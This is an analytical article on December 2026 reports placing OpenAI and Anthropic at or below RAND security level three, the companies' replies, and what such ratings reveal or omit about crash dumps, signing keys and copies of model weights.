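In December 2026, the Financial Times reported assessments that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below RAND's security level three (SL-3). Free Press Journal (2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, as saying they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the US National Security Agency, said that the companies could do much more and that the government should require it.

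The evidence behind the rating is thin. The newspaper relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters couldn't independently verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The press accounts don't name the assessors or explain their methods. They also don't specify whether the assessors used RAND's 2024 description of level three or its 262 newer controls, which could give different results.

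Neither company disputed the rating in its reply. Protothema reports that Anthropic said more investment was needed against advanced state-backed attackers, and that OpenAI called model security a main priority and described several layers of protection, including AI tools. According to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and strictly limited the use of its development computers. These steps are expensive for a company competing closely with its rivals. The report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models.

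Anthropic's August 2026 risk report supports a rating near level three. In it, Anthropic said its protections target criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. They don't cover sophisticated insiders or states that use previously unknown flaws, and Anthropic said no leading developer could stop such attackers. Level three is supposed to cover insiders, so this exclusion may partly explain a rating slightly below it. Anthropic also recommends level four for the whole industry, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, so it is asking for more than it has achieved.

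### What a rating reveals about crash dumps

A rating near level three suggests that a company has basic protections around its debugging environment, such as strong logins, monitoring and some control over who can copy weights. A criminal would have to get past these to steal an old crash dump. A capable state agency probably could get past them and take anything valuable in the dumps.

The rating doesn't show whether the dumps contain anything valuable. A company could move up a level by improving its logins and monitoring while its signing program kept writing keys into crash dumps. It could also remove every secret from its dumps and stay at the same level because its buildings were easy to enter.

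Anthropic's report is more detailed than a single number but has the same limitation. The ten controls that ai.rud.is lists include two-person approval for access to weights, restrictions on which programs can run, and hourly login checks for powerful cloud accounts. All of these would help protect a dump, but none deals with what a dump contains or when the company deletes it. Anthropic may well have rules on both, but an outsider can't tell from the list.

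Companies have a fair reason to withhold some details, because a list of machines that failed a crash test would show thieves which ones to target. But they could safely publish the number of crash tests they ran, the share of machine types covered and the age of their oldest accepted signing key. Reporting an old key would be embarrassing, but it would give little help to a thief who had a copy, since the thief could already try the key to see if it worked. The number of unregistered weight copies is more sensitive, because attackers who saw a high number would know that searching was worthwhile. A company could give that figure to an auditor who also checks how much storage the scans covered.
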